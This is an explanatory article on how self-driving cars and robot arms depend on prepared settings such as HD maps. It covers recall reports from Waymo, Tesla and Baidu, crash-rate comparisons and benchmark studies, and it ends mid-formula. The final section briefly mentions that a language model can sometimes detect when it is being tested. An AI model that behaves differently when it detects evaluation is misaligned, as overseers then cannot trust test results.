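Complete driving models now use the same training methods. *Lao Siji* (2026), which adapts an open-source driver-assistance model to follow a route, removes the route from 25% of its training samples for robustness. But there are few closed-loop tests of whether such measures help, and one is discouraging. In *LaWanle* (2026), Gao, Gao and colleagues further trained a driving model on recoveries from steering errors, with the navigation route distorted. In one simulator, two versions of this training raised the share of turns the model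 completed by 8 and 9 percentage points, but a comparison copy trained for equally long on no new data improved nearly as much. Most studies of map noise report no such comparison. However, the model had the correct route for the turns in this test, so the training might still help when the route is wrong.

The map faults in these experiments also differ from those on real streets. Deleting lines is a fairly mild fault. In the NavMapFusion tests, the network did worse than with no map only after more than 70% of its map was removed. Omissions can still be serious, though. Waymo's 2024 recall, after a car hit a utility pole, involved a road edge missing from the map. A map of the wrong place did more harm in the NavMapFusion tests, where the network using it scored 4.6 points lower than the network without a map. But such a map conflicts with the cameras nearly everywhere, which gives a network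 many chances to reject it. The map of the rebuilt street would still show the buildings, the junctions and every neighbouring road correctly, with only the lanes off by two metres.

Average scores can hide this kind of error. In *ArgoTweak*, Wild, Valencia and Jensfelt (2025) trained copies of one network on maps damaged in different ways: random noise, deleted or shifted lines, scripted edits, or realistic changes made by hand. The copies scored between 71.5 and 77.7, but on inspection only the one trained on realistic changes could redraw a complicated alteration. The copies trained on noise made small corrections to the old layout. Wild and colleagues also scored changed and unchanged parts of the map separately, counting a line only if the network had correctly identified whether it had changed. One network with an overall score of 77.5 got 79.0 on the unchanged parts and 14.7 on the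 changed parts.

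## What has failed on real roads, and was the map to blame?

According to the published accounts, only one of the six failures described here involved a faulty map. In the others, a car misjudged the road ahead or lost help it relied on. These are prominent cases, not a random sample, so they can't show how often maps cause accidents.

Most of the details come from the companies themselves. In the United States, a manufacturer that finds a safety defect must report it to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety regulator. The form has a field for the cause of the defect, but Waymo gave none in any of the three reports below, so readers have to infer it from the company's descriptions of the defect and the repair.

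To compare the cases, it helps to ask what had changed, which environmental support failed, whether the car detected the problem, and what the fix changed.

### A pole in an alley

On 21 May 2024, an empty Waymo car hit a wooden utility pole while pulling over at low speed in an alley in Phoenix, Arizona. Nobody was hurt. Waymo recalled 672 vehicles, which meant sending them new software and a new map.

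Waymo's account, in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-049* (2024), lists both the driving software and the map as recalled components. A collision could happen when four conditions held at once:

- The pole stood within the boundaries of the road, and the map had no hard road edge between the pole and the surface for driving.
- The perception software gave the pole a low "damage score", presumably an estimate of how much harm a collision would do.
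- The pole was in the car's intended path, for example because the car was pulling over beside it.
- There was no other object near the pole that the car would have avoided.

Nothing suggests that the alley had changed, so the pole was probably there when Waymo made the map. In that case, the map was incomplete rather than out of date, and faster updates would not have helped. The car's software detected the object and gave it a score but did not detect that the score was wrong, so the failure was silent.

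The map and the perception software should have backed each other up, but the map lacked the road edge and the software gave the pole too low a score. Correcting either error should have kept the car clear of the pole. The map and the software were therefore both partly to blame, and a test that varied one condition at a time could easily have missed the fault.

A car with no map would have lacked that road edge too. In this alley, the incomplete map probably left the Waymo car about as safe as a mapless car with the same perception, so Rw, the risk with a wrong map, was close to R0, the risk with none. The Waymo car could have been less safe if engineers had relied on the usually reliable map to keep cars away from poles and tuned the damage score accordingly, leaving the car less likely to avoid a pole on its own. Waymo hasn't published enough to show whether they did.

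To fix the problem, Waymo updated the software to respond better to poles and added hard edges to the map near them. By 6 June, all the affected cars had both updates. A map correction alone would have protected the cars only from poles that Waymo's staff had found.

### Closed freeways

Construction zones look like a better match for the rebuilt street. In April 2026, six Waymo cars in Phoenix drove past signs for closed ramps and into planned construction zones on freeways, one on 11 April and five on 19 April. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it introduced measures to improve awareness of closures. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones marking a lane closure and entered lanes with active construction. Waymo restricted freeway driving again, and in June it recalled 3,871 vehicles.

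The road had changed in these cases, but Waymo does not attribute the entries to the map. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), the software failed to recognize the construction zone, gave too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards, or both. The report lists only the driving system as a component, whereas the 2024 report also listed the map. No published evidence supports the guess that a map showing open lanes made the cars more likely to drive past the signs and cones.

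Waymo doesn't name any support that failed, either. The Phoenix cars did not recognize the closure signs. It is less clear whether the Bay Area cars detected the problem, because Waymo's "and/or" covers two different faults. A car may fail to recognize a row of cones, which calls for better perception, or it may recognize them but drive between them because it gives priority to something else on the freeway, which calls for different priorities.

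The new software addresses both faults. It also makes a car slow down when it detects that it *may* be in a construction zone, which offers some protection if the car is late to recognize one. Waymo also added support outside the car by changing its operations to better identify planned construction zones and allow more remote assistance when a car enters one. The company began to resume freeway driving on 25 June.

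### A flooded road

In another case, on 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car came to a flooded section of a road with a 40 mph limit in San Antonio, Texas. The car detected water that might be too deep to cross, but it slowed down and kept going. The Washington Times (2026) reported that the flood swept the car away and that nobody was hurt. Waymo recalled 3,791 vehicles.

The car's sensors detected the water, so it mattered little that the map didn't show it. The fault was in what the car then decided to do. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) describes the defect as a tendency, on higher-speed roads, to slow but not stop for a lane that may be too flooded to cross.

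On the day of the incident, Waymo began using map changes and weather-related controls to keep its cars out of conditions in which they were more likely to encounter a flooded, higher-speed road. Waymo was still developing the final remedy when NHTSA (2026) acknowledged the recall.

The interim fix kept cars away from likely floods but did not change what a car would do when it reached floodwater. It was a sensible first step that Waymo could take within hours, but it made the cars more dependent on environmental support, since their safety now relied partly on weather information and on choosing the right roads to avoid. If a water main burst on a dry day, a car could still encounter a flood that these controls did not cover.

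### Glare, fog and dust without an HD map

Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, uses only cameras and requires a human driver to supervise it. NHTSA opened an inquiry in October 2024 after four reported crashes in poor visibility. By March 2026 it had identified nine crashes, one of them fatal, according to NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026).

In these cases, the view from the cameras changed. Tesla's software includes what NHTSA calls a degradation detection system, which is supposed to detect when glare, fog or dust has made the cameras unreliable and then warn the driver. In the crashes NHTSA reviewed, the system either did not detect the poor visibility or gave no warning until immediately before the crash. NHTSA found more crashes of this kind in Tesla's answers. In those, FSD had also lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

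The environmental support here is the driver. This support can fail even when the driver is willing and able to take over, because a warning a moment before impact leaves no time to do so. NHTSA is concerned that drivers may not have been aware that conditions had become too difficult for FSD. The driver of a supervised system should be watching the road all the time and can see fog without being told. But fog that a person can see through may still be too thick for the software, and the driver has no way to tell when it is.

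An HD map would not have revealed the vehicle ahead. The cars in these crashes needed a better way to detect traffic, or at least an earlier warning, so radar is more relevant than a map. Tesla began dropping radar and relying on cameras alone in mid-2021, and NHTSA has asked for all material related to an internal Tesla document titled "Radar Saves Us". The document's contents are not public, and its title alone is weak evidence.

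Tesla began developing an update to the warning system on 28 June 2024, the day after it reported the fatal crash of November 2023. By Tesla's analysis, the update might have affected three of the nine crashes if the cars had had it. In March 2026, NHTSA still did not know when Tesla had released the update or which cars had it. NHTSA also suspects that there were more than nine such crashes, because limitations in Tesla's data and labelling prevented a consistent search for them.

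The inquiry was still open in July 2026, and NHTSA had not concluded that FSD is defective. In March, NHTSA had upgraded the inquiry to an engineering analysis, a more detailed stage. The analysis covers about 3.2 million vehicles and adds six recent incidents that may be related. *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), NHTSA's letter to Tesla dated 2 July, contains 24 sets of questions, with answers due on 12 August.

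Some of the questions concern the trade-off between early warnings and false alarms in any system that monitors itself. Lowering the threshold for declaring poor visibility gives drivers more notice of real trouble, but it also makes the system react to harmless haze with unnecessary alerts or braking. NHTSA asked Tesla how often the detector had been right, how often it had missed poor visibility or raised a false alarm, and what Tesla had changed to reduce false alarms. It also asked why a 2024 update had turned the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed its chime.

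### The San Francisco blackout

On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to about a third of San Francisco, and traffic lights went dark. Waymo told the CPUC, the state commission that oversees driverless taxis, that 829 of its cars drove in the affected area at some point between noon and 11 pm.

Waymo designs its cars to treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, where vehicles take turns. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* reports that the company's cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. At some of them, however, a car requested confirmation from a remote worker and waited for an answer. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) explains that the worker advises the car on the safest action but doesn't steer it. These requests piled up, and cars stood waiting in junctions and traffic lanes.

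Waymo's product director for driving behaviour, Chinmay Jain, told city supervisors that the cars had few difficulties early in the blackout, according to The Voice of San Francisco. By evening, the growing number of requests was overloading remote assistance. *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (Frances Wang, 2026) reports that officials cited nearly 1,600 stoppages of at least two minutes. One car could account for several of these. If each stop involved at most one junction, the cars crossed at least 5,400 dark signals without a long wait.

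Even so, the stops affected other people. City officials showed video of fire engines and buses stuck behind Waymo cars. Waymo's representative told the commission in January that stalled cars had obstructed emergency vehicles in a "small number of instances", according to Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026). The city's transport authority, the SFCTA, reports that the surge also delayed answers on Waymo's hotline for emergency crews, which they would call about a stalled car.

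The traffic lights and the remote assistance failed, but nothing in these accounts suggests that the map was wrong. The cars detected their problem, but requesting help and waiting is safe only if help comes quickly or the car waits somewhere harmless.

In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, the legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith argues that standards should rule out waiting in such places. He has long wanted the industry's definition of a minimal risk condition, the state a car should reach when it can't continue its trip, to include a minimum standard of safety. If a car pauses in a traffic lane where a human driver would not, Smith thinks it arguably belongs in level 3 of the industry's scale, where a person must be ready to take over, rather than level 4, where the car must handle the driving alone in the conditions it was designed for.

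Several experts at first suspected that the blackout had cut off mobile phone service, so the cars couldn't reach the staff. Smith raised that possibility too, but also suggested that the cars might have rejected the advice they received or that Waymo might have managed the queue badly. Waymo later attributed the problem to a backlog, which fits best with a shortage of staff or a badly managed queue, though some connections may also have been lost.

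### Why every car asks at once

A help line with plenty of staff for an ordinary day can still fail soon after a blackout begins. In a hypothetical example, 800 cars are on the road and ten remote workers each need one minute per request, so together they can answer 10 requests a minute, or 600 an hour.

On an ordinary day, each car sends a request every four hours on average, so the fleet sends 200 an hour. If the cars run into difficulty independently of one another, the hourly total will nearly always stay between about 160 and 240. The company appears to have three times as many staff as it needs.

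After the power fails, each car reaches a dark signal every 5 minutes and requests confirmation at one in ten, so it sends one request for every 50 minutes of driving. Together, the 800 cars send 800 / 50 = 16 requests a minute. The staff can answer 10, so the backlog initially grows by 6 cars a minute.

The growth slows down because a waiting car sends no new requests. If W cars are waiting, 800 − W are still driving, and the backlog stops growing when new requests match the answers:

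(800 − W) / 50 = 10, which gives W = 300

At that point 300 cars are standing in the streets, and each waits 300 / 10 = 30 minutes. The queue grows gradually, with about 135 cars waiting after half an hour and about 210 after an hour, so the fleet would seem to cope at first, much as Jain described.

More generally, suppose N cars each drive for T minutes between requests, and the staff can answer c requests per minute. The number of waiting cars then settles at about N − cT. If N − cT is negative, the staff can keep up.

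| Invented scenario | Requests per minute at the start | Possible answers per minute | Cars waiting once the queue settles | Typical wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary day | 3.3 | 10 | under 20 | about 1 minute |
| Blackout | 16 | 10 | 300 | 30 minutes |
| Blackout, half as many cars | 8 | 10 | under 20 | about 1 minute |
| Blackout, half as many requests per car | 8 | 10 | under 20 | about 1 minute |
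| Blackout, twice as many staff | 16 | 20 | under 20 | about 1 minute |

The fleet had become too large for Waymo's confirmation requests. Halving it removes the jam without any change to the software, so testing a single car could not have revealed the problem. This agrees with Waymo's explanation that it introduced the requests early in its deployment and that they had worked in smaller outages.

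The real situation was probably worse than calculated in one respect, because a stopped car also blocks the cars behind it. Smith saw some Waymo cars blocking others in pictures from that night. To clear such a jam, staff may have to answer the car at the front before the one that has waited longest, and a system that treats every car separately won't find the right order.

Waymo's main fix matches the row with fewer requests per car. It began sending its cars information about regional power outages so that they could cross dark junctions "more decisively", and it promised better emergency plans and more training for emergency crews. The outage information should reduce the staff's workload, but each car now crosses some junctions without the staff check that Waymo used to think worthwhile. The company presumably judged that its cars had been more cautious than necessary, and it had some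 evidence for that from 7,000 crossings in one day.

It seems Waymo could have foreseen the jam. Missy Cummings, a former safety adviser at NHTSA, told Axios that this was "not an edge case", because California often loses power. Waymo had already programmed each car to handle dark signals, but it had apparently not prepared for hundreds of cars encountering them on the same evening.

### The Wuhan stoppage

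On the evening of 31 March 2026, driverless taxis from Baidu's Apollo Go service stopped in the middle of roads across Wuhan, China. A traffic police officer said at least 100 cars were affected, according to Reuters' *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say* (2026). Some passengers were stuck for nearly two hours. The doors opened, but people were afraid to step out into heavy traffic. Police reported no injuries, although videos showed that other vehicles had rear-ended some of the stopped cars.

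No official finding on the cause has been published. The police gave "system failure" as a preliminary explanation, which is too broad to identify the fault. On 2 April, a city transport official said that the authorities would publish the results of their investigation. FintecDaily's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆，停摆四个月后重启* (2026) reports that by early September Baidu had still not disclosed what went wrong or what it had changed.

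The leading theory is that the cars lost contact with Baidu's central computers. In *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale*, Wang Zhen (2026) quotes Zhu Xichan, a professor at Tongji University, who considered this more likely than a fault in the driving software because so many cars had stopped together. A passenger, Lu Guanggu, said an automated message in the car cited a "network issue". His car had stopped on an elevated ring road and moved off the main carriageway only after the emergency call system responded. If his account is right, the car could still drive and was waiting for outside help, which also points to a communication problem.

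Some Chinese coverage now treats the theory as established. 凤凰网科技's *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026), for example, names a broken connection to the cloud platform as the root cause but cites no official finding. Other shared faults, such as a bad software or map update, could also stop a fleet at once. FintecDaily mentions that Apollo Go suspended service in August 2024 because of a map fault. This doesn't show that the map failed again in 2026, but it does mean that nobody outside the investigation can rule the map out.

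The cars did detect that something was wrong. One passenger's screen showed a message that the driving system had an abnormality and that staff would arrive in about five minutes, but nobody had come after ten. As in San Francisco, the cars stopped where they were, which is a serious hazard on a fast road. Zhu argued that they should have been able to pull over.

It is unclear what failed or what Baidu fixed. Service returned in August, at first only in outlying districts with simpler traffic. On 18 August, Apollo Go updated the risk notice in its app to list network failures, lost communications and power cuts among the known risks that passengers accept when they order a ride. Passengers now agree to bear these risks, but the update does not reduce them.

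China suspended new licences for highly automated vehicles after the stoppage, according to Bloomberg's *China Suspends Autonomous Driving Permits After Baidu Outage* (2026). *La Chine autorise de nouveau la circulation des robotaxis* (San Vicente, 2026) reported in July that authorizations had resumed. A draft mandatory standard, completed in June, would require a car's onboard system to handle the situation safely when communications are unstable or remote assistance fails. A company could still use remote staff to get its cars moving sooner, but the cars would have to reach safety without their help.

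## Which approach is safer, and which works in new places?

The incidents above show how driverless cars fail, but measuring how often they fail requires dividing crashes by miles driven. Waymo, which uses HD maps, publishes detailed figures for both. Tesla, which does not use them, has far fewer driverless miles and publishes much less about them.

### Waymo's record

Waymo reports that its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. Nobody inside supervised the driving, though remote staff could advise the cars. The company compares its cars' crashes with those of human drivers in the same areas, regardless of who was at fault.

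| Crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human drivers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |
| Any injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |
| Airbag opened in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |

The first row rests on about 3 Waymo crashes, where human drivers would have had about 58.

Driverless companies have to report even light contact that causes damage, while many human crashes never reach the police. To correct for this, Waymo raises the human rate in the "any injury" row, using a federal estimate that 32% of injury crashes are never reported to police. It doesn't adjust the other two human rates, which if anything makes Waymo look slightly worse.

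Location matters even more. Human drivers have 6.71 injury crashes per million miles in San Francisco and 1.95 in Phoenix, so a fleet could look much safer just by moving to Phoenix. Waymo adjusts for this by giving more weight to the parts of each city where its cars drive most. It can't yet adjust for the time of day, and its human figures leave out freeways. The human figures also include drunk and distracted drivers, so they don't show how Waymo compares with a careful driver.

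Waymo's own researchers wrote the peer-reviewed papers behind this method. The earlier paper, by Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, covered 7.14 million miles and found 85% fewer injury crashes than human drivers had. A later one covered about 56 million miles and found 85% fewer suspected serious injuries, according to eWeek's *Waymo’s Safety Stats Are So Good*.

*Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* describes a separate analysis by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group funded by insurers. Its researchers kept only crashes serious enough that a human driver would probably have reported them to the police, which were 22% of the 736 they examined from several companies. Over about 50 million driverless miles, Waymo's rate of such crashes was 68% lower than the human rate. The gap is smaller than in Waymo's figures, but IIHS also counted crashes without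 injuries. It seems fairly safe to conclude that Waymo's cars crash less than the average human driver on the streets they serve.

### Tesla's record

Tesla's driverless cars had covered nearly 3.2 million km (about 2 million miles) by the end of September 2026, according to *特斯拉加速切割“旧故事”，马斯克回应“FSD入华* (苏, 2026). Waymo's fleet drives more than 4 million miles a week, so it covers that distance in about half a week.

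At first, an employee called a safety monitor sat in the front seat of Tesla's robotaxis. Tesla began removing the monitors in January 2026. In *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans* (2026), Motorhead, a newsletter writer critical of Tesla, tallied the company's crash reports to NHTSA. The reports include 19 crashes with a monitor on board and 24 without one.

Tesla's driverless cars had 3 crashes in each of May, June and July, then 9 in August and 6 in September. They had logged about 380,000 miles by late July and added roughly 1.6 million by the end of September. These figures suggest that crashes grew more slowly than miles for the driverless cars, although Motorhead argues that crashes grew faster. If Tesla counted miles the same way throughout, the crash rate roughly halved, but this estimate is based on very few crashes.

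In July, Tesla's AI chief said the driverless cars had covered those 380,000 miles with "zero notable incidents" (Compton, 2026, *Tesla touts 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles with ‘zero notable incidents’*). Motorhead's tally includes at least six driverless crashes by then, so "notable" must exclude some reported crashes.

But a raw count of reports can also mislead. In Dallas, a Tesla robotaxi drove over a pothole at about 29 mph, and a passenger said they had sought medical care. The Machine Record's *A Tesla autonomous vehicle (Tesla Model Y) was involved in a crash* shows that the federal data lists this as a crash with a minor injury and hospitalization. Loynds (2026), in *Tesla's Cybercab Has Crashed 8 Times Already, Electrek Reports*, reports eight crashes in two months for the Cybercab, which Tesla designed as a robotaxi. Four happened in driverless service at about 8 km/h or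 less. The two that caused injuries happened in high-speed trials with a test driver on board, according to Webtekno's *Tesla'nın Robotaksileri İçin İlk İki Ay Pek de İyi Geçmedi*.

Injury crashes are a better basis for comparison, but Tesla has had hardly any. Motorhead mentions one in driverless service. If that was the only one, Tesla's rate is about 0.5 per million miles, close to Waymo's 0.67. But with a single crash, the 95% interval is about 0.01 to 2.8, so Tesla's true rate could be a small fraction of Waymo's or four times as high.

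"Driverless" also means something different in the two fleets. Waymo's remote staff give the car advice, while Tesla's can steer, brake and accelerate. Motorhead found five Tesla crashes in which a remote operator was driving, three of them since January. More than 2,700 reports from Waymo and Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, contained no such crash. In four of the five Tesla crashes, the car had stopped or could not proceed before the operator took over. So a Tesla that gets stuck may rely on a remote driver, a kind of environmental support that a Waymo car doesn't have.

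### Why the crash rates can't settle the argument about maps

Even if Tesla had as many miles as Waymo, a difference in crash rates would not show how much the maps affect safety. Waymo's cars also have lidar and radar. The fleets drive in different cities and at different speeds, get different help from remote staff, and may differ in how readily they slow down or stop. Waymo has also had many more years to correct its mistakes.

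The data on the types of crash that Waymo avoids can't separate the map's effect from other causes. Waymo's cars had 2 injury crashes that involved no other vehicle or person, where human drivers would have had about 72, and 15 injury crashes with other vehicles at junctions, where human drivers would have had about 404. A map that marks road edges and traffic lights could well help with both, but so could lidar, obeying the speed limit and never driving drunk.

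We also can't learn much from these figures about the effect of a wrong map. If Waymo's maps are right nearly everywhere, its crash rate is almost entirely R1, the risk with a correct map. R0 (the risk with no map) and Rw (the risk with a wrong map) barely affect it. To measure R0 and Rw, Waymo would have to test the same car on the same streets with its map removed or altered, presumably in simulation or on a closed course.

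### Driving in a city and being shown safe there

All of Waymo's 271.3 million miles come from five areas: Phoenix (92.1 million), the San Francisco Bay Area (82.4), Los Angeles (67.1), Austin (21.1) and Atlanta (8.6). The total apparently leaves out newer places such as San Antonio.

Tesla's list of driverless cities was already about as long in July 2026. EVwire listed Austin, Dallas, Houston, Miami, Orlando and Tampa, while the Bay Area service still used a safety driver and Phoenix and Las Vegas were in preparation. However, service in a listed city may cover only a few neighbourhoods with a handful of cars. NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2026) put Tesla's robotaxi fleet at about 1,000 vehicles in October, compared with the 3,871 that Waymo recalled in June.

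With a human supervisor, cars without HD maps have gone much further. Tesla's supervised system was available in nine EU countries by the autumn, and customers there had driven more than 160 million km with it, according to 苏's article. After its 90-city tour, Wayve reported driving in 500 cities.

That is good evidence that these systems can drive in a great many places, which no company has matched with HD maps, but much weaker evidence that they would be safe there without a person behind the wheel. Wayve logged a little over 10,000 hours on its 90-city tour, or about 200,000 miles at an assumed average of 20 mph. Its cars had a person behind the wheel, but even a perfect record without one would have shown little about safety, because human drivers would average fewer than one injury crash over that distance at the rate in Waymo's comparison.

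Waymo has the same difficulty whenever it enters a new city. Over its early miles in Atlanta, human drivers would have had about 1.2 crashes with serious or fatal injuries, and Waymo had none, as CleanTechnica's *Waymo Shares Stunning Safety Update* (2026) reports. If crashes happen independently, the chance that a fleet exactly as risky as human drivers would have none is

e^(−1.2) ≈ 0.30

So luck alone could easily explain that result. By June, the expected number of serious crashes had risen to about 1.9, which lowers the chance of having none by luck to 15%. To get that chance below 5%, Waymo would need to drive roughly 14 million miles in Atlanta without a serious crash, a distance over which about 3 would be expected.

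Less serious crashes are more common, so they provide evidence sooner. Waymo's injury-crash rate in Atlanta was 87% below the human rate, a difference too large to be chance. The reductions in its older cities range from 65% in Los Angeles to 90% in San Francisco, so Waymo's way of entering a city seems to have worked in Atlanta too. This is evidence for the whole process, of which mapping is only one part, along with months of supervised driving and simulation.

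Tesla has also come to expand city by city. Before it launched in Austin, its chief executive, Elon Musk, described the technology as "a general solution that works anywhere". A year later, according to The Standard's *Teslas once bullish tone on robotaxis shifts*, Tesla executives told investors that they were expanding this way partly because regulations differ between cities and partly because the company wanted to fix software and operational problems in a small fleet first. Neither reason involves a map, so a company that gives up HD maps saves the cost of the survey but still has to learn how its cars perform in each place.

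### Training in one city and testing in another

Researchers can better isolate how well a model transfers between cities by keeping the model the same and changing only the city where it trains. The results depend heavily on what the researchers measure.

The end-to-end model SparseDrive, trained only on Boston, planned paths that were roughly twice as far from the human driver's path in Singapore as in Boston, probably in part because traffic in Singapore keeps to the left. Its collision rate also rose, from 0.01% in Boston to between 0.10% and 0.51% in the three Singapore districts. The Boston figures may make the model look better than it is, because many nuScenes test streets are also training streets.

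*Coordinating Perception and Planning for Test-Time Adaptation in End-to-End Driving* then let the model adjust itself during the drive. At each moment, the software compared the model's earlier prediction of the car's position with where the car actually went, and slightly changed a small share of the network's weights to reduce the error. It also rewarded the model for confident detections. This recovered between 10% and 36% of the accuracy lost in Singapore, and the collision rate fell in all three districts. However, a human was driving in these recordings, so the model was learning from a good driver's path. A driverless car that compared its plans with its own movements would get much weaker corrections.

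*CityGen* (Qian, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested transfer in the other direction, from Singapore to Boston, and compared the results with those from training on both cities. Without Boston in the training data, the score for detecting objects fell by 38% and the score for drawing the road layout fell by 43%. Planning worsened less: the planned paths were only 20% farther from the human path, and the collision rate rose from 0.37% to 0.44%.

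The planning may not have been as robust as it looks, because it was measured on the open-loop nuScenes test, where a network without cameras did well by continuing the car's earlier motion. Qian and colleagues also trained a version on artificial images that combined Boston's appearance with Singapore's road layouts. It still detected objects less well than the model trained on both cities, but its collision rate was slightly lower, at 0.35%, so small differences between rates this low probably don't mean much.

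### Practising on the new city's map

In *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations*, Wang, Rahmani and colleagues (2026) first trained a driving program to imitate human drivers in Boston. In nine-second closed-loop simulations of scenes from Singapore, the program reached its goal only 42% of the time.

Companies usually respond to such a problem by recording human drivers in the new city. Wang and colleagues instead developed NOMAD, which adapts the program using a lane-level map, the speed limits and a rough figure for traffic density. It works as follows:

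1. Software places vehicles at random on the Singapore map and gives each one a goal.
2. Copies of the same program drive all the vehicles, so they practise against one another. This is called self-play.
3. A vehicle earns 1 point for reaching its goal and loses 0.75 for a collision and 0.75 for leaving the road.
4. The training procedure adjusts the program to earn more points, with a penalty for drifting away from the Boston version.

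In simplified form, the procedure maximizes

points earned − 0.08 × D(Boston program, new program)

where D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much two sets of probabilities differ. Here it grows when the new program stops considering actions that the Boston program thought likely. The penalty preserves human habits such as smooth braking, which the points don't reward. When Wang and colleagues left out both the Boston program and the penalty, the vehicles reached nearly all their goals but moved less like human drivers.

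| Program tested in Singapore | Reached its goal | Realism (0 to 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Imitated drivers in Boston | 42% | 0.68 |
| Imitated drivers in 3,200 Singapore scenes | 55% | 0.70 |
| NOMAD | 87–94% | 0.76–0.77 |
| Recorded human drives, converted to the simulator's steps | 88% | 0.81 |

The realism score compares features such as speed, acceleration and distance to other vehicles with those of human drivers in Singapore. NOMAD has a range of scores because the researchers kept several versions with different trade-offs between the two measures.

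Most of the improvement came from the vehicle staying on the road. The share of attempts that failed because the vehicle left the road fell from 36.0% to 0.9%, and the share that failed because of a collision fell from 3.9% to 0.7%. NOMAD also worked when adapting a program from Singapore to Boston, where it cut the failure rate from 63% to 14%. In one Boston scene, the unadapted program kept to the left, as in Singapore, drifted into the oncoming lane and hit another vehicle head-on within four seconds.

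That program drove on the wrong side of the road even though the simulator gives each vehicle the nearby lanes and road edges directly, without cameras. The program had not misread the road, so better sensors or a perfect HD map would not have been enough to make it safe in a new city. It also had to learn how to drive on the roads the map described.

Extra practice alone wasn't enough either. When Wang and colleagues gave the program the same self-play in Boston and then tested it in Singapore, it improved much less, because it needed the map of the place where it would drive. NOMAD thus removes the need for the human demonstrations but relies on the map instead. A company that refuses to put HD maps in its cars might still want them for training.

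Wang and colleagues don't claim that their program is ready for real streets. In the main tests, it controlled all the moving vehicles, so every driver had the same habits, unlike in real Singapore traffic. The map also leaves out some parking areas and many local customs. They note that Wayve's large models can already drive without retraining in cities that resemble their training data, but they think that cities with very different traffic still require new demonstrations. Self-play on a map might replace some of those demonstrations, provided the map is current enough that the program doesn't practise on streets that have since changed.

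## Do other AI systems behave safely only in prepared settings?

Robot arms and language models also get most of their training and testing in settings that people have prepared. The comparison with maps works well for robot arms, many of which store the positions of objects around them. It works less well for language models, because nobody has a list of the conditions their good behaviour depends on, and a model can sometimes detect when it is being tested.

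### Reaching for where the bottle used to be

Many new robot arms run on a vision-language-action model, a network that takes in camera pictures and a written instruction and outputs arm movements. Researchers often compare these models on LIBERO, a benchmark of simulated tabletop tasks such as putting a bottle of salad dressing into a basket. In *LIBERO-PRO*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) point out that LIBERO tests a model on the same tasks it trained on. The objects, instructions and backgrounds are identical, and the starting positions differ too little for a person to notice. Driving researchers made a similar mistake when they tested networks on the same streets they had used for training.

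Zhou and colleagues took robot arm models that succeed more than 90% of the time on the standard test and changed the scene or the instruction. When they replaced the salad dressing with alphabet soup, the arm picked up the soup. When they removed the bottle, the arm closed its gripper where the bottle usually stood. When they replaced the instruction with random letters, the arm still put the salad dressing in the basket.

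They also moved the target object step by step. Two models, OpenVLA and π0, failed every time once the object was more than 0.2 of the simulator's length units from its usual place. A stronger model, π0.5, still succeeded sometimes at up to about 0.4 units.

In the training recordings, the bottle's position predicted the right movement as well as its appearance did. A network could therefore use position as a shortcut, just as the driving models that copied a privileged expert used route points. The standard LIBERO test measures only R1, the risk when the surroundings are as expected. A test with the bottle moved measures Rw, because the network's memory of the table is then wrong.

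These benchmarks measure task completion and don't track injuries. An arm that grasps at air usually does no damage, but a real arm reaching for a remembered position could grab whatever is there now, including somebody's hand.

### Changing one thing at a time

Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *LIBERO-Plus*, tested ten models under seven kinds of change. These are some of the success rates, in percent:

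| Change | OpenVLA | π0 | UniVLA | OpenVLA-OFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.5 | 94.2 | 95.2 | 97.1 |
| Camera moved | 1.1 | 15.8 | 4.3 | 59.7 |
| Arm starts in a different pose | 4.1 | 6.6 | 50.3 | 37.2 |
| Instruction reworded | 26.8 | 61.0 | 71.8 | 81.5 |
| Lighting | 4.4 | 79.6 | 59.1 | 85.8 |
| Background | 25.3 | 78.5 | 80.0 | 92.4 |
| Objects added or moved | 31.6 | 70.4 | 34.3 | 77.1 |

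Some of these failures don't come from memorization. If the camera moves, every object appears in a different part of the picture. A network that learned to turn picture positions directly into arm movements will then reach for the wrong place, even if it has memorized nothing about the table. This is closer to a car misjudging its position on a correct map. A second camera on the arm's wrist helped a great deal. OpenVLA-OFT has one, and a version without it scored only 16.8% when the main camera moved.

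The results in the bottom row look much better than the near-total failure that Zhou and colleagues report for moved objects, partly because the row combines two changes. Adding extra objects to the table hardly affected several models, while moving the target caused most of the drop in performance. The size of the movement probably matters too.

The fairly good scores for reworded instructions are misleading. Fei and colleagues gave OpenVLA-OFT a blank instruction, and on one group of tasks it did about as well as before. When they changed the goal, for example from picking up the alphabet soup to picking up the tomato sauce in the same scene, success fell almost to zero, and the arms tended to carry out the original task. OpenVLA-OFT had done well with reworded instructions largely because it ignored them. A system that doesn't react to a changed input may be robust, or it may not be using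 that input. Testers can tell which only by making a change that should alter the system's behaviour.

The robot arms did use their cameras, since success fell to nearly zero when Fei and colleagues blacked out every picture. The driving model, by contrast, scored well on NAVSIM from memories alone. This is probably because a gripper has to meet an object exactly, while a car can do well for four seconds by staying in its lane.

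Real surroundings often change in several ways at once. If two changes did their damage independently, the success rate under both would be

success with change A × success with change B / success with neither

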